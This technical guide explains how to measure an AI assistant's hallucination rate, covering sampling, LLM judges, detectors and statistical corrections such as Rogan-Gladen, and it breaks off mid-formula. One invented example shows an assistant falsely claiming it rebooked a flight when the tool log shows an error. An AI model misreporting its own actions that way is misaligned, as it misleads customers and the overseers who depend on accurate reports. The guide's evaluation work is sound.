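Relying too heavily on the score backfires. When Dobi and colleagues raised it to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show an effective sample size, a rough estimate of how many equally weighted items would be as informative:

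effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For the invented sample of 500 flagged and 500 other conversations, it is only about 550.

The team has to save each conversation's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because that chance may be impossible to reconstruct after the detector changes. The team should also wait for late verdicts. Liu warns that if violations take longer to confirm than to rule out, leaving out unfinished cases makes the violation rate look too low.

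### What complaints add

Complaints such as "that's not what your website says" are easy to collect and sometimes point to errors that an LLM judge would miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve them, with or without a simulated user's comment. The comment raised the smaller model's success rate from 43% to 78% and the larger one's from 86% to 96%. In the cases where the larger model fixed the error only with the comment's help, an LLM judge shown the fixed and unfixed answers side by side preferred the fixed one only 55% of the time.

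However, the number of complaints is a poor measure of the error rate because it also depends on how many wrong answers customers notice and report. Suppose 4,000 of the invented airline's customers get a wrong answer, 10% of them notice and 20% of those who notice complain. The airline receives 80 complaints. If it makes the feedback button more prominent and 40% of those who notice complain, it receives 160, although the assistant is no less accurate.

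Users rarely give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in about 2% of conversations. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of Asta, a set of AI research tools, gave feedback on under 2% of reports.

Users who do give feedback are not typical. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said that mostly unhappy people reply to automated requests for feedback. Even serious complaints may not come through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some participants with a potentially harmful answer to report skipped the buttons and looked for another way to report it, often because they thought the buttons were just for voting.

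Customers also can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers to 77 people. Those who relied on the model most tended to accept the misinformation even when they hesitated. High satisfaction doesn't show that customers got correct answers either. A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describes an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more even when they made less accurate decisions. The review adds that direct studies of assistants run by organisations are still rare, so nobody knows what share of wrong answers an airline's customers would catch.

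The team should read complaints and add confirmed errors to its list of known mistakes, but leave them out when calculating the error rate. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

### How many conversations a rare pattern needs

A sample that is large enough to track the overall rate can easily miss a rare pattern altogether. If a pattern occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that a uniform sample of n contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this must equal 0.05:

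(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

The calculation presented as a web search, mentioned earlier, is a real pattern of this kind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the full paper on OpenAI's study of production traffic, reports it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Suppose a pattern affects 35 in 100,000 of the invented airline's conversations, or about 35 customers a week. The team needs to check 3 ÷ 0.00035, or about 8,600, conversations to be 95% sure of including an affected one. Its weekly sample of 1,000 has a 30% chance of including one.

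The judge also has to recognise the case. If it catches one in five, the team needs five times as many conversations, about 43,000. At 1,000 a week, that would take ten months.

One case rarely convinces anyone that there is a pattern. For a 95% chance of including at least three cases, the team needs about 6.3 ÷ p conversations, or 18,000 here, even with a perfect judge. By Liu's rule of thumb, estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value takes about 100 cases. At this rate, that means some 286,000 conversations, nearly three weeks of the airline's entire traffic.

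An error can affect many customers without appearing in a sample. If a perfect judge finds no case of some error in 1,000 conversations, the team can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 300 customers a week.

Even a very large study has a limit of this kind. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could expect to detect patterns as rare as about 3 in 100,000. The airline can't sample enough conversations to match this, so it has to look for rare errors where they are more likely, using complaints, detectors that need little compute, and extra samples from high-risk topics.

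### Conversations that the team may not read

According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, conversation logs may contain personal data that an operator cannot legally share without consent, and commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing.

OpenAI's main analyses of ChatGPT left out many kinds of conversation. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with file attachments.

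The sample therefore excludes people who opted out of sharing data, business users of ChatGPT Enterprise, and customers of any company, such as an airline, that builds its assistant on the API. It also excludes requests to summarize an uploaded contract, although these give a model plenty of opportunity to misstate a source. Temporary Chats are missing too, and people may choose them for health or money problems, where a false answer could do particular harm. The paper acknowledges that its rates best represent the filtered traffic.

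Reweighting can't fix this, because the excluded conversations had no chance of being picked. Suppose 80% of the airline's customers consent to checks, and 3% of their conversations contain a hallucination. If the rate among the other 20% is 8%, the overall rate is 4%. The team will measure 3%, and a larger sample will only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. A new consent form could also change the measured rate by changing who is in the sample, so the team should record the consent rate alongside the hallucination rate.

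If its agreements allow, the airline can compare the topics, languages and transfers to human agents in the two groups without reading any conversations. If these differ greatly, the measured rate may not apply to everyone. Where the obstacle is sending data to an outside supplier, the team can avoid the gap by running the logging and the judge on its own servers, an option that Langfuse offers.

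Removing personal details can also destroy evidence. Without the booking reference, nobody can check the assistant's claim that it cancelled a flight. The airline can avoid this by comparing the claim with its booking database and storing the result before deleting the reference.

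## Building a judge that can check the claims

Once a team has stored the conversation, the retrieved pages and the tool log together, it can use a second model to check whether the answer was true. The simplest judge reads all of this in one prompt and returns "hallucination" or "no hallucination". That verdict is hard to check because it doesn't show which sentence the judge flagged or what it compared the sentence with. A more careful design splits the answer into claims, finds evidence for each one, decides whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts.

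### One answer with three claims

Suppose a customer of the invented airline is ill and wants to fly on Friday instead, with a stop in Toronto. The assistant replies: "With a doctor's note you can change your flight without paying the change fee. I have moved you to Friday's flight. You won't need a visa for your stop in Toronto." The reply and the evidence below are invented too.

The judge first rewrites the answer as claims that make sense on their own. "I have moved you" becomes "The assistant moved this customer's booking to Friday's flight." OpenAI published its instructions for this step with GPT-5. They require self-contained sentences with the pronouns replaced, and exclude claims that are repeated or irrelevant to the question. They also limit the list to real-world facts, such as those about people, places and events. An airline that copied the instructions unchanged might lose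 the claim about the booking, so it should add that the assistant's own actions count.

Splitting can introduce errors. If the judge shortens the first claim to "This customer can change her flight without paying the change fee", it drops the doctor's note. The policy page then contradicts a claim that the assistant never made. OpenAI guards against this by also showing the checking model the original response and telling it to ignore errors that appear only in the rewritten claim.

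The judge then looks for evidence and gives each claim a verdict.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger with a doctor's note can change flights without paying the change fee | The policy page in force that day grants this | Supported |
| The assistant moved the booking to Friday's flight | The tool log shows that the booking system returned an error | Contradicted |
| This customer needs no visa for her stop in Toronto | The policy pages do not cover visas, and the record does not give her nationality | Uncheckable |

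One contradicted claim is enough to mark this answer as a hallucination. If the visa claim were the only doubtful one, the answer would be harder to classify, because the judge can't check that claim. Counting uncheckable claims as true understates the hallucination rate, and counting them as false overstates it. The team can report both figures, and the gap between them will narrow as the evidence improves. If 4% of answers contain a contradicted claim and another 3% contain only an uncheckable one, the rate is between 4% and 7%, leaving aside the judge's mistakes.

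### Supplied documents or web search

The right evidence depends on the kind of claim. A web search can find the entry rules for the visa claim, but for a refund claim it might return an old copy of the policy or another airline's page.

A judge that works from supplied documents can report unsupported claims separately from contradicted ones. Biswas and Vernier, in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, describe a judge that makes this distinction, built at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The judge treats the documents as correct, and customers can choose to flag both kinds of claim or only contradictions. The invented airline might flag both for refunds, where its documents are complete, and only contradictions for general travel advice.

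OpenAI's web-based checker can run up to three searches for each claim. It labels the claim "true", "false" or "unsure" and records the address and a snippet of each page it used, so a person can review the verdict quickly. But a web page, like a linked policy page, may have changed since the assistant answered.

Problems also arise when the judge and the assistant have different information. A model without web access may respond that no reliable information about a topic is available online, and a judge with a browser may then find some. When OpenAI tested models without browsing, it instructed its checker not to count such statements as errors. In other cases, the judge has less information than the assistant. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a rise in apparently fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details caused some false alarms. For example, a judge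 that cannot see the travel date a customer gave may flag it as made up when the assistant repeats it.

### Counting claims, answers or conversations

The hallucination rates per claim and per response can change by very different amounts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response.

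In an invented example, an assistant makes six claims per answer, and 12% of its claims are wrong. If errors are independent, 54% of its answers contain at least one. A new version makes eight claims per answer, and 9% of its claims are wrong, so 53% of its answers contain at least one error. The error rate per claim has fallen by a quarter, but customers are almost as likely as before to get an answer with a mistake.

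The seriousness of the errors also matters. The figures in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* work out to about 0.6 wrong claims per response for gpt-5-main, but only 11.6% of its responses contained a major error. Many of the wrong claims must have been minor, or concentrated in the same responses. An airline, for example, would want its judge to distinguish a mistake about a terminal café from a mistake about a refund.

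Some claims can be understood only from the whole conversation, since the customer may have given the relevant facts several messages earlier. The assistant may also correct itself later. The invented airline counts a conversation as containing a hallucination if any answer in it does, so long conversations are more likely to be counted. If the team stores a verdict for every claim, it can calculate the rate per claim, per answer or per conversation.

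A judge can also check for one known error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both whether a response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error a user had flagged. Checking for a known error is easier because the judge knows what to look for, but it will not reveal a new kind of mistake.

### One prompt or several stages

Biswas and Vernier's judge works in two stages. First, a model looks for every point where the answer and the documents disagree. For each one, it has to quote the relevant words from both and explain the disagreement, but it can withdraw the objection if the quotes turn out to agree. A smaller model then puts the result into a fixed format, and a program reads off the verdict. Formatting comes second because strict format rules can make a model reason less well.

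Datadog compared its judge with a prompt written by another company, Patronus AI, running both on GPT-4o. The test used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people labelled the hallucinations. Datadog's judge had a sensitivity of 83% and a precision of 79%, compared with 68% and 91% for the Patronus prompt. For every 100 hallucinated answers, Datadog's judge caught 83 and raised about 22 false alarms, while the Patronus prompt caught 68 and raised about seven.

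On a second dataset, HaluBench, the Patronus prompt did slightly better overall. Many of HaluBench's hallucinations come from a model told to alter correct answers, so they may be less like real mistakes. The comparison comes from the company that sells the judge, and the two prompts differ in several ways, so it doesn't show that working in stages caused the improvement. But it shows that a new prompt can halve the share of hallucinations a judge misses, even with the same model. A team that edits its judge's prompt therefore has to measure the judge again.

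More stages also make the judge more expensive to run and give it more places to fail. For its tests on public benchmarks, OpenAI used one call to list the claims and another to check each group of up to ten. An answer with eight claims would need two calls and up to 24 searches. If the first call misses a claim, later calls won't check it.

### The same model family or another

A judge built on the same model as the assistant may make the same factual mistakes. If both learned the same outdated visa rule, a judge that relies only on its training will mark the error as correct. Giving the judge the current rule reduces this risk but may not remove it.

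A judge might also be biased towards text like its own. On the public benchmarks, OpenAI used o3 to grade answers from both o3 and gpt-5-thinking. If o3 graded its own answers too leniently, its measured error rate would be too low and gpt-5-thinking's lead would be understated, so this bias can't explain the lead. But o3 could have graded all OpenAI models too leniently, which would have made every error rate too low. The test did not measure either bias, and neither did Biswas and Vernier's.

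A team can measure self-preference by giving two judges the same confirmed errors from two assistants. In an invented example, a judge from family A accepts 30% of the wrong claims by an assistant from family A but only 15% of those by an assistant from family B. A judge from family B accepts 20% of both. Family A's errors are no harder for the second judge to catch, so the first judge probably favours its own family.

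Judges from different families may also catch different errors. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four models mark the wrong passages in solutions to maths problems. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 68 to 76 on four sets of problems. Combining all four models' marks, with weights learned from labelled examples, scored about 78. A plain average scored only 60 because the weaker models lowered the result.

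A second judge is therefore worth adding if the team knows how far to trust each judge. But the gain may be smaller than it looks, because the reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, which are from the same family as two of the four models.

### What OpenAI's 75% agreement shows

People agreed with OpenAI's web-searching grader on 75% of claims, and OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. This suggests that the human labels were not a reliable standard for judging the grader. Checking details such as obscure dates takes patience, so a person may accept a plausible claim that a model with a search tool would look up. But OpenAI doesn't report how many disagreements it inspected or how often the people were right. The hallucinations section of its GPT-6 Astra card, published a year later, gives no newer agreement figure.

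Even with perfect human labels, 75% agreement would not show how many errors the grader missed, because the other 25% combines missed errors and false alarms. Suppose people have correctly labelled 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The table shows three hypothetical judges.

| Judge | False claims caught, of 100 | Sound claims wrongly flagged, of 900 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
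| A | 90 | 240 | 75% |
| B | 10 | 160 | 75% |
| C, which never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Judges A and B have the same agreement, although B misses nine times as many false claims. Judge C is useless even though it has the highest agreement.

The people in OpenAI's check also saw only the claims the grader had extracted. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, two of them false, and the grader lists eight, including only one of the false ones. If the grader judges all eight correctly, agreement is 100%, but it has missed half the errors. To find such omissions, people have to read whole answers and mark the false statements before they see the judge's list. The team can then estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is needed to correct the measured rate.

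### Cheaper detectors and a two-tier arrangement

Running a judge with web search on all 100,000 of the airline's weekly conversations would be expensive. One cheaper option is to train a small classifier to tell hallucinated answers from sound ones using the assistant's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. The classifier adds very little computation, but it requires access to the activations, which an operator that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't have.

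Another option is a small classifier that reads only the text. Min and colleagues trained several, which score each word or part of a word without writing an explanation. On a set of maths problems, the smallest scored 64, compared with 55 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, and 71 for o4-mini. Unlike an LLM judge, these classifiers can't quote the policy sentence that an answer contradicts, so their flags take longer to review.

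*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five low-cost "decision models" with GPT-6 Sol on 9,852 samples covering five types of hallucination. It concludes that the cheaper models are practical for some types but need validation before use. Accuracy improved with confidence cascades, in which one model passes low-confidence cases to another.

A two-tier monitor runs a detector that needs little compute on all traffic, and an LLM judge on whatever the detector flags plus a random sample of the rest. OpenAI has used two tiers to look for dangerous biology content, with a classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a reasoning model that then examines them. In tests, the classifier found 96% of the biology conversations, and 74% of its flags were correct. The reasoning model found 84% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples.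 With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

The biology classifier has an easier task than a hallucination detector, because the subject of a conversation is visible in its text, while a false refund promise can look exactly like a true one. The invented airline would probably do better to use its first tier to find all refund promises and claims of completed actions, whether true or false, and leave the checking to the judge. The first tier also limits what the judge can find, because a hallucination that the first tier misses reaches the judge only if it falls in the random share.

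*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes a scheme that reduces the computation needed to detect hallucinations. The scheme sorts questions by risk, then sends 40% to a small classifier and the rest to heavier methods that generate five extra responses. This cut computation by a factor of about 1.7 but lowered the estimated AUROC to 0.634, from 0.688 for the best single method. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated output a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Cherif calls the 0.634 estimate an upper bound, because the real figure depends on how well the scheme sorts the questions.

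### How detectors perform on unfamiliar data

A low-compute detector is not much use if it works only on its training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) did the same across six domains, including law, finance and code. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) mixed three kinds of question. All three studies used activations, and the table gives their results as AUROC.

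| Study | Detector | Familiar or single domain | Unfamiliar or mixed domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Simple linear classifier | 0.80 on RAGTruth | 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of reading questions |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Classifier using a few selected neurons | 0.78 on average | 0.56 on average |
| Yeats and colleagues | Score for how spread out the activations are | 0.92 on multiplication | 0.57 on multiplication, historical dates and counting together |

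Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detection methods on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where all scored between 0.48 and 0.55. They traced much of the earlier success on RAGTruth to a shortcut, which was to recognize which of the dataset's three tasks an answer came from. One of the models they studied hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, but in only about half of its other answers. A rule that flagged all data-to-text answers and no others scored 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, one of the best published detectors at the time.

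A detector at the invented airline could take the same shortcut. If most errors concern rebooking, it may learn to recognise the topic rather than the errors. It would look accurate across all traffic but would fail to separate right from wrong answers about rebooking, and it would miss an answer based on a misread refund page. The team can catch this by measuring the detector's accuracy within each topic.

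Vaddi and Vaddi found some exceptions to the general failure. Detectors trained on law scored 0.70 on science, and those trained on science scored 0.72 on law. But one model's detector, trained on code, scored 0.21 on moral questions, so it tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Some of the test sets were very small, and the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when a model misjudged the tone of a financial news item, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the tasks.

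In the tests by Yeats and colleagues, the detector failed on mixed questions because the typical score depended more on the subject than on whether the answer was right. No single threshold, the score above which a detector flags an answer, could work for all three subjects. Their remedy is to compare each answer with altered versions of itself. For 46 × 53, the correct answer is 2438, and the altered versions are 2433, 2436, 2437, 2439, 2440 and 2443. The detector scores all seven, and the normalised score is:

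normalised score = (score of the answer − average score of the altered versions) ÷ standard deviation of the altered versions' scores

A correct answer should score lower than altered versions of it, whatever the subject. With this change, AUROC on the mixed questions rose to between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the type of score. That is a large gain, but the test covered only one model and template sentences with a single number in each. An airline could alter "ten days" in the same way, but it is much less clear which altered versions to use for "you will get your money back".

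### When transfer is only a matter of base rates

Good results on a new dataset can also be misleading. Cherif set thresholds for six detection methods on one group of questions and tested them on others. The small models gave wrong answers to 93% of questions in one group, 74% in another and 2.5% in the third. Thresholds from the 74% group gave an average F1, now on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.85 on the 93% group but only 0.06 on the 2.5% group.

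The 0.85 is weak evidence of successful transfer, because a detector that flagged every answer would have scored 0.96 on that group. The same detector would have scored 0.05 on the group with few errors. Cherif concludes that the frequency of hallucinations explains the pattern better than any difference between the methods. A supplier's F1 from a test in which half the answers are hallucinated is therefore a poor guide to performance on the invented airline's traffic, where 4% of conversations contain a hallucination. Flagging everything would score 0.67 on the supplier's test and 0.08 on the airline's traffic.

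### Partial transfer, and whether LLM judges do better

Text classifiers have transferred somewhat better. Min and colleagues trained one on maths solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, and it also worked well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Qwen model. But its score fell from 65 to 41 on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it scored 49 and 41 on two benchmarks of code written by GPT-4o-mini. Adding code and Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the code scores to 74 and 70, but the score on Gemini's maths reached only 42. An airline that changes the model behind its assistant may therefore need to test its detector again, even if customers ask the same questions.

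LLM judges are likely to transfer better because they read the relevant policy in the prompt and don't have to learn the subject from labelled examples. Biswas and Vernier's results suggest this. Between HaluBench and the harder RAGTruth, their judge's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.81, while that of Lynx, a smaller model built to detect hallucinations, fell from 0.84 to 0.73. But the F1 of GPT-4o with the Patronus prompt fell from 0.86 to 0.78, almost as much as Lynx's. The advantage may therefore lie in the prompt rather than in LLM judges generally.

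An LLM judge did less well in Cherif's study, scoring 0.51, which is close to guessing. But Cherif ran every model on a single modest graphics card, so the judge can't have been large. Meta's panel of judges, described earlier, did no better than chance on live conversations before its revision. These results do not establish that LLM judges transfer better than detectors that need less compute. A fair test would give both the same outputs from several domains, without changing the prompt or the threshold from one domain to the next.

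Until someone runs such a test on conversations like the airline's, the airline should check any judge or detector against human labels from its own traffic, separately for each topic and language. *CrossHallu* (2026) points out that researchers have studied most detectors that use activations mainly in English, so if the airline uses one, this check is especially important for its Portuguese conversations.

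## Measuring what the judge misses and correcting the rate

To correct the invented airline's apparent rate of 8% to the true 4%, the team first has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It does this with a calibration sample, a set of conversations that people and the judge have both labelled.

### Why people must label conversations the judge passed

A team that reads the conversations the judge flags every week already has some human labels, but those labels measure only the judge's precision. A judge with 40% precision could be catching almost every hallucination or only a tenth of them. The hallucinations it misses are all in conversations it passed, so people have to read some of those too.

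Finding the judge's misses by reading passed conversations at random is slow. The judge would pass about 92,000 of the airline's 100,000 weekly conversations, and about 800 of those would contain a hallucination, so a reader would find one in about every 115 conversations.

The team can save effort by sampling flagged and passed conversations separately. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 conversations and people label 1,000 of them, with these invented results:

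| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800 | 9,200 |
| Conversations that people label | 300 | 700 |
| Hallucinations that people find | 120 | 6 |
| Estimated hallucinations in the whole group | 320 | 79 |

The last row scales each count up to the size of its group. The judge's estimated sensitivity is therefore 320 ÷ (320 + 79), or 80%. Without the scaling, the estimate would wrongly be 120 ÷ 126, or 95%.

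The 80% estimate depends heavily on the six hallucinations found among the passed conversations. If people had happened to find three, it would be 89%, and if they had found nine, 73%. The specificity estimate is much more certain because most of the labelled conversations are sound.

A team can also use the judge's verdicts to choose what people check next. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a method for this that keeps the estimate valid no matter when the team stops labelling.

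### When the people disagree

Any correction based on a calibration sample treats the human labels as the truth, so labelling errors carry over into the corrected rate. One precaution is to hide the judge's verdict from the labeller. *CrossHallu* did this, and its expert and judge agreed on 91.1% of items. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented software packages and functions in code, added a second step. People labelled 138 responses blind, then re-examined every response on which they and the judge disagreed. Measured against the final labels, the judge had a sensitivity of 93% and a precision of 89%. The second step corrects some labelling errors, but it can only raise agreement between the labels and the judge, because nobody rechecks errors that the person and the judge both missed.

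Mistakes in human labels are common enough to matter. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two people re-examined disputed labels in two well-known sets of news summaries. In 84 of the disputes, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original human label, and the new reviewers sided with the models in 70 of these. The reviewers had read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, and they worked from their own definitions of hallucination. They still disagreed with each other at first on 12% of the disputed summaries in one set and 17% in the other.

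When human reviewers make the same errors as the judge, the judge looks better than it is. Suppose that 1,000 conversations contain 40 hallucinations, of which the judge catches 32, and that reviewers overlook five of the other eight. They count 35 hallucinations, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 91% instead of 80%, and the corrected rate comes out at 3.5% instead of 4%. Reviewers can do just as much damage by marking sound conversations as hallucinations. If they do this to 1% of the 960 sound conversations, they add about ten false cases to the 40 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check everything the first one marks and a random sample of the rest.

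Some disagreements have no right answer. If the airline's policy says that refunds take five to ten working days and the assistant says "about a week", two careful people could label the answer differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that forcing a single "gold label" onto such items can change which judge a team selects and what it concludes about the system. The airline could keep both labels and calculate the rate each way.

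People disagree even more about the type of hallucination. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, the judge caught 92.2% of the hallucinations that people had marked. But in 32 cases, the judge and the people both found a hallucination and disagreed about its type or location. An overall hallucination rate is therefore easier to calibrate than separate rates for each type.

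### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The judge's flags include the hallucinations it catches and the sound conversations it wrongly flags:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

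true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. For the invented airline, with an apparent rate of 8%, it gives:

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 0.04

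The correction fixes the total but does not identify which 60% of the flags are wrong.

When hallucinations are rare, the corrected rate depends much more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity. If the specificity were 94%, the same 8% would correspond to a true rate of 2.7%, and if it were 96%, to 5.3%. Lowering the sensitivity by ten points only moves the corrected rate to 4.6%, and raising it by ten points only moves it to 3.5%.

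Using error rates measured elsewhere is therefore risky. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini, as a judge, missed only 0.46% of the wrong answers on TruthfulQA and flagged 8.5% of the right ones, but notes that this does not establish the judge's accuracy on the paper's other dataset. Putting those figures into the formula would give the airline a hallucination rate below zero.

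Lee and colleagues also give a margin of error that covers the uncertainty in both samples. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, it is:

margin = 1.96 × √(A + B + C) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- A = apparent rate × (1 − apparent rate) ÷ number of conversations judged
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of sound conversations labelled
- C = (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of hallucinations labelled

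Suppose the judge reads 10,000 of the invented airline's conversations and people label a separate random sample of 1,000, which contains 40 hallucinations. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of 2.0 percentage points either way. Running the judge on all 100,000 conversations would reduce the margin only to 1.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Labelling 500 hallucinations and 500 sound conversations instead would widen it to 2.6 points, although the team would have a much more precise estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

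Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and passed 90% of right ones, with people labelling 200 answers. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

But the 1,000 human labels alone would give the airline a margin of 1.2 points, smaller than the corrected margin of 2.0. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be to improve on the human labels alone. At a true rate of 4%, it needs sensitivity and specificity of about 97% each, if the two are equal. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough to beat the same number of human labels, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

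The correction can still save work if the team labels 1,000 conversations once and uses them as the calibration sample for many weeks, rather than labelling 1,000 every week. This depends on the judge making the same errors at the same rates throughout.

### How a new pattern escapes the correction

A judge's sensitivity is an average over the kinds of hallucination in the calibration sample. A judge may catch nearly all invented refund rules and almost no false claims about completed bookings. Its sensitivity therefore changes when the mix of errors changes, even if the judge itself is unchanged.

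Suppose a new pattern of hallucination appears in 3% of the invented airline's conversations, all of which would otherwise have been free of hallucinations. The true rate rises from 4% to 7%, but the judge catches only a tenth of the new cases.

| Kind of conversation | Share of traffic | Share of these that the judge flags | Flags, as a share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hallucinations | 4% | 80% | 3.20% |
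| New pattern | 3% | 10% | 0.30% |
| Sound | 93% | 5% | 4.65% |
| All | 100% | | 8.15% |

The apparent rate has risen only from 8% to 8.15%, which is one or two more flags in a sample of 1,000. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rate is (0.0815 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 4.2%. The team would report almost no change in a week when 3,000 more customers received false information. The judge's overall sensitivity has fallen to 50%, and if the team knew that and used the new value, the formula would give 7%.

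The apparent rate barely changes because the judge was already flagging 5% of these conversations by mistake. If it also caught only 5% of the new pattern, the apparent rate would not change.

People who read conversations the judge passed would notice the new pattern much sooner. A random sample of 300 passes contains about three hallucinations in an ordinary week and about eleven after the new pattern arrives. A small weekly check of passes is therefore a better safeguard than a large calibration sample from last year.

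A change in topics can distort the correction too. Suppose the judge's specificity is 91% on rebooking and 96% on everything else, which averages about 95% in a normal week. During the strike described earlier, rebooking rises from 20% to 50% of the invented airline's traffic, and the true rate rises to 5%. The judge wrongly flags more conversations, and the old correction, based on 95% specificity, gives 6.9%. The team can avoid this by correcting each topic separately and weighting the results by share of traffic, but this requires enough labels for every topic. Lee and colleagues suggest the same approach for other features that affect a judge, such as response length.

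*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), on judges that move between domains, treats different kinds of shift as separate hypotheses because each correction relies on a different assumption. Reweighting by topic works only if the judge is as accurate within each topic as it was before, and a new pattern of hallucination can break that assumption. The judge may also change, which *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses with repeated human checks.

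### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative to the Rogan-Gladen correction does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's rate on a large sample and subtracts the judge's average error on a smaller random sample that people have labelled:

estimate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate on the labelled sample − people's rate on the labelled sample)

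If the hypothetical airline's judge flags 8% of both samples and people find hallucinations in 4% of the labelled sample, the corrected rate is 8% − (8% − 4%) = 4%.

Prediction-powered inference is most useful when the labelled sample differs by chance from the full set of conversations. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 conversations but 9% of the 1,000 that people label, and people find hallucinations in 4.6% of the 1,000. The higher flag rate suggests that hallucinations are more common in the labelled sample than in the full set. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the full one-point difference in flag rates from 4.6%, which gives an estimate of 3.6% for all 10,000.

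This adjustment is too large, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

estimate = people's rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

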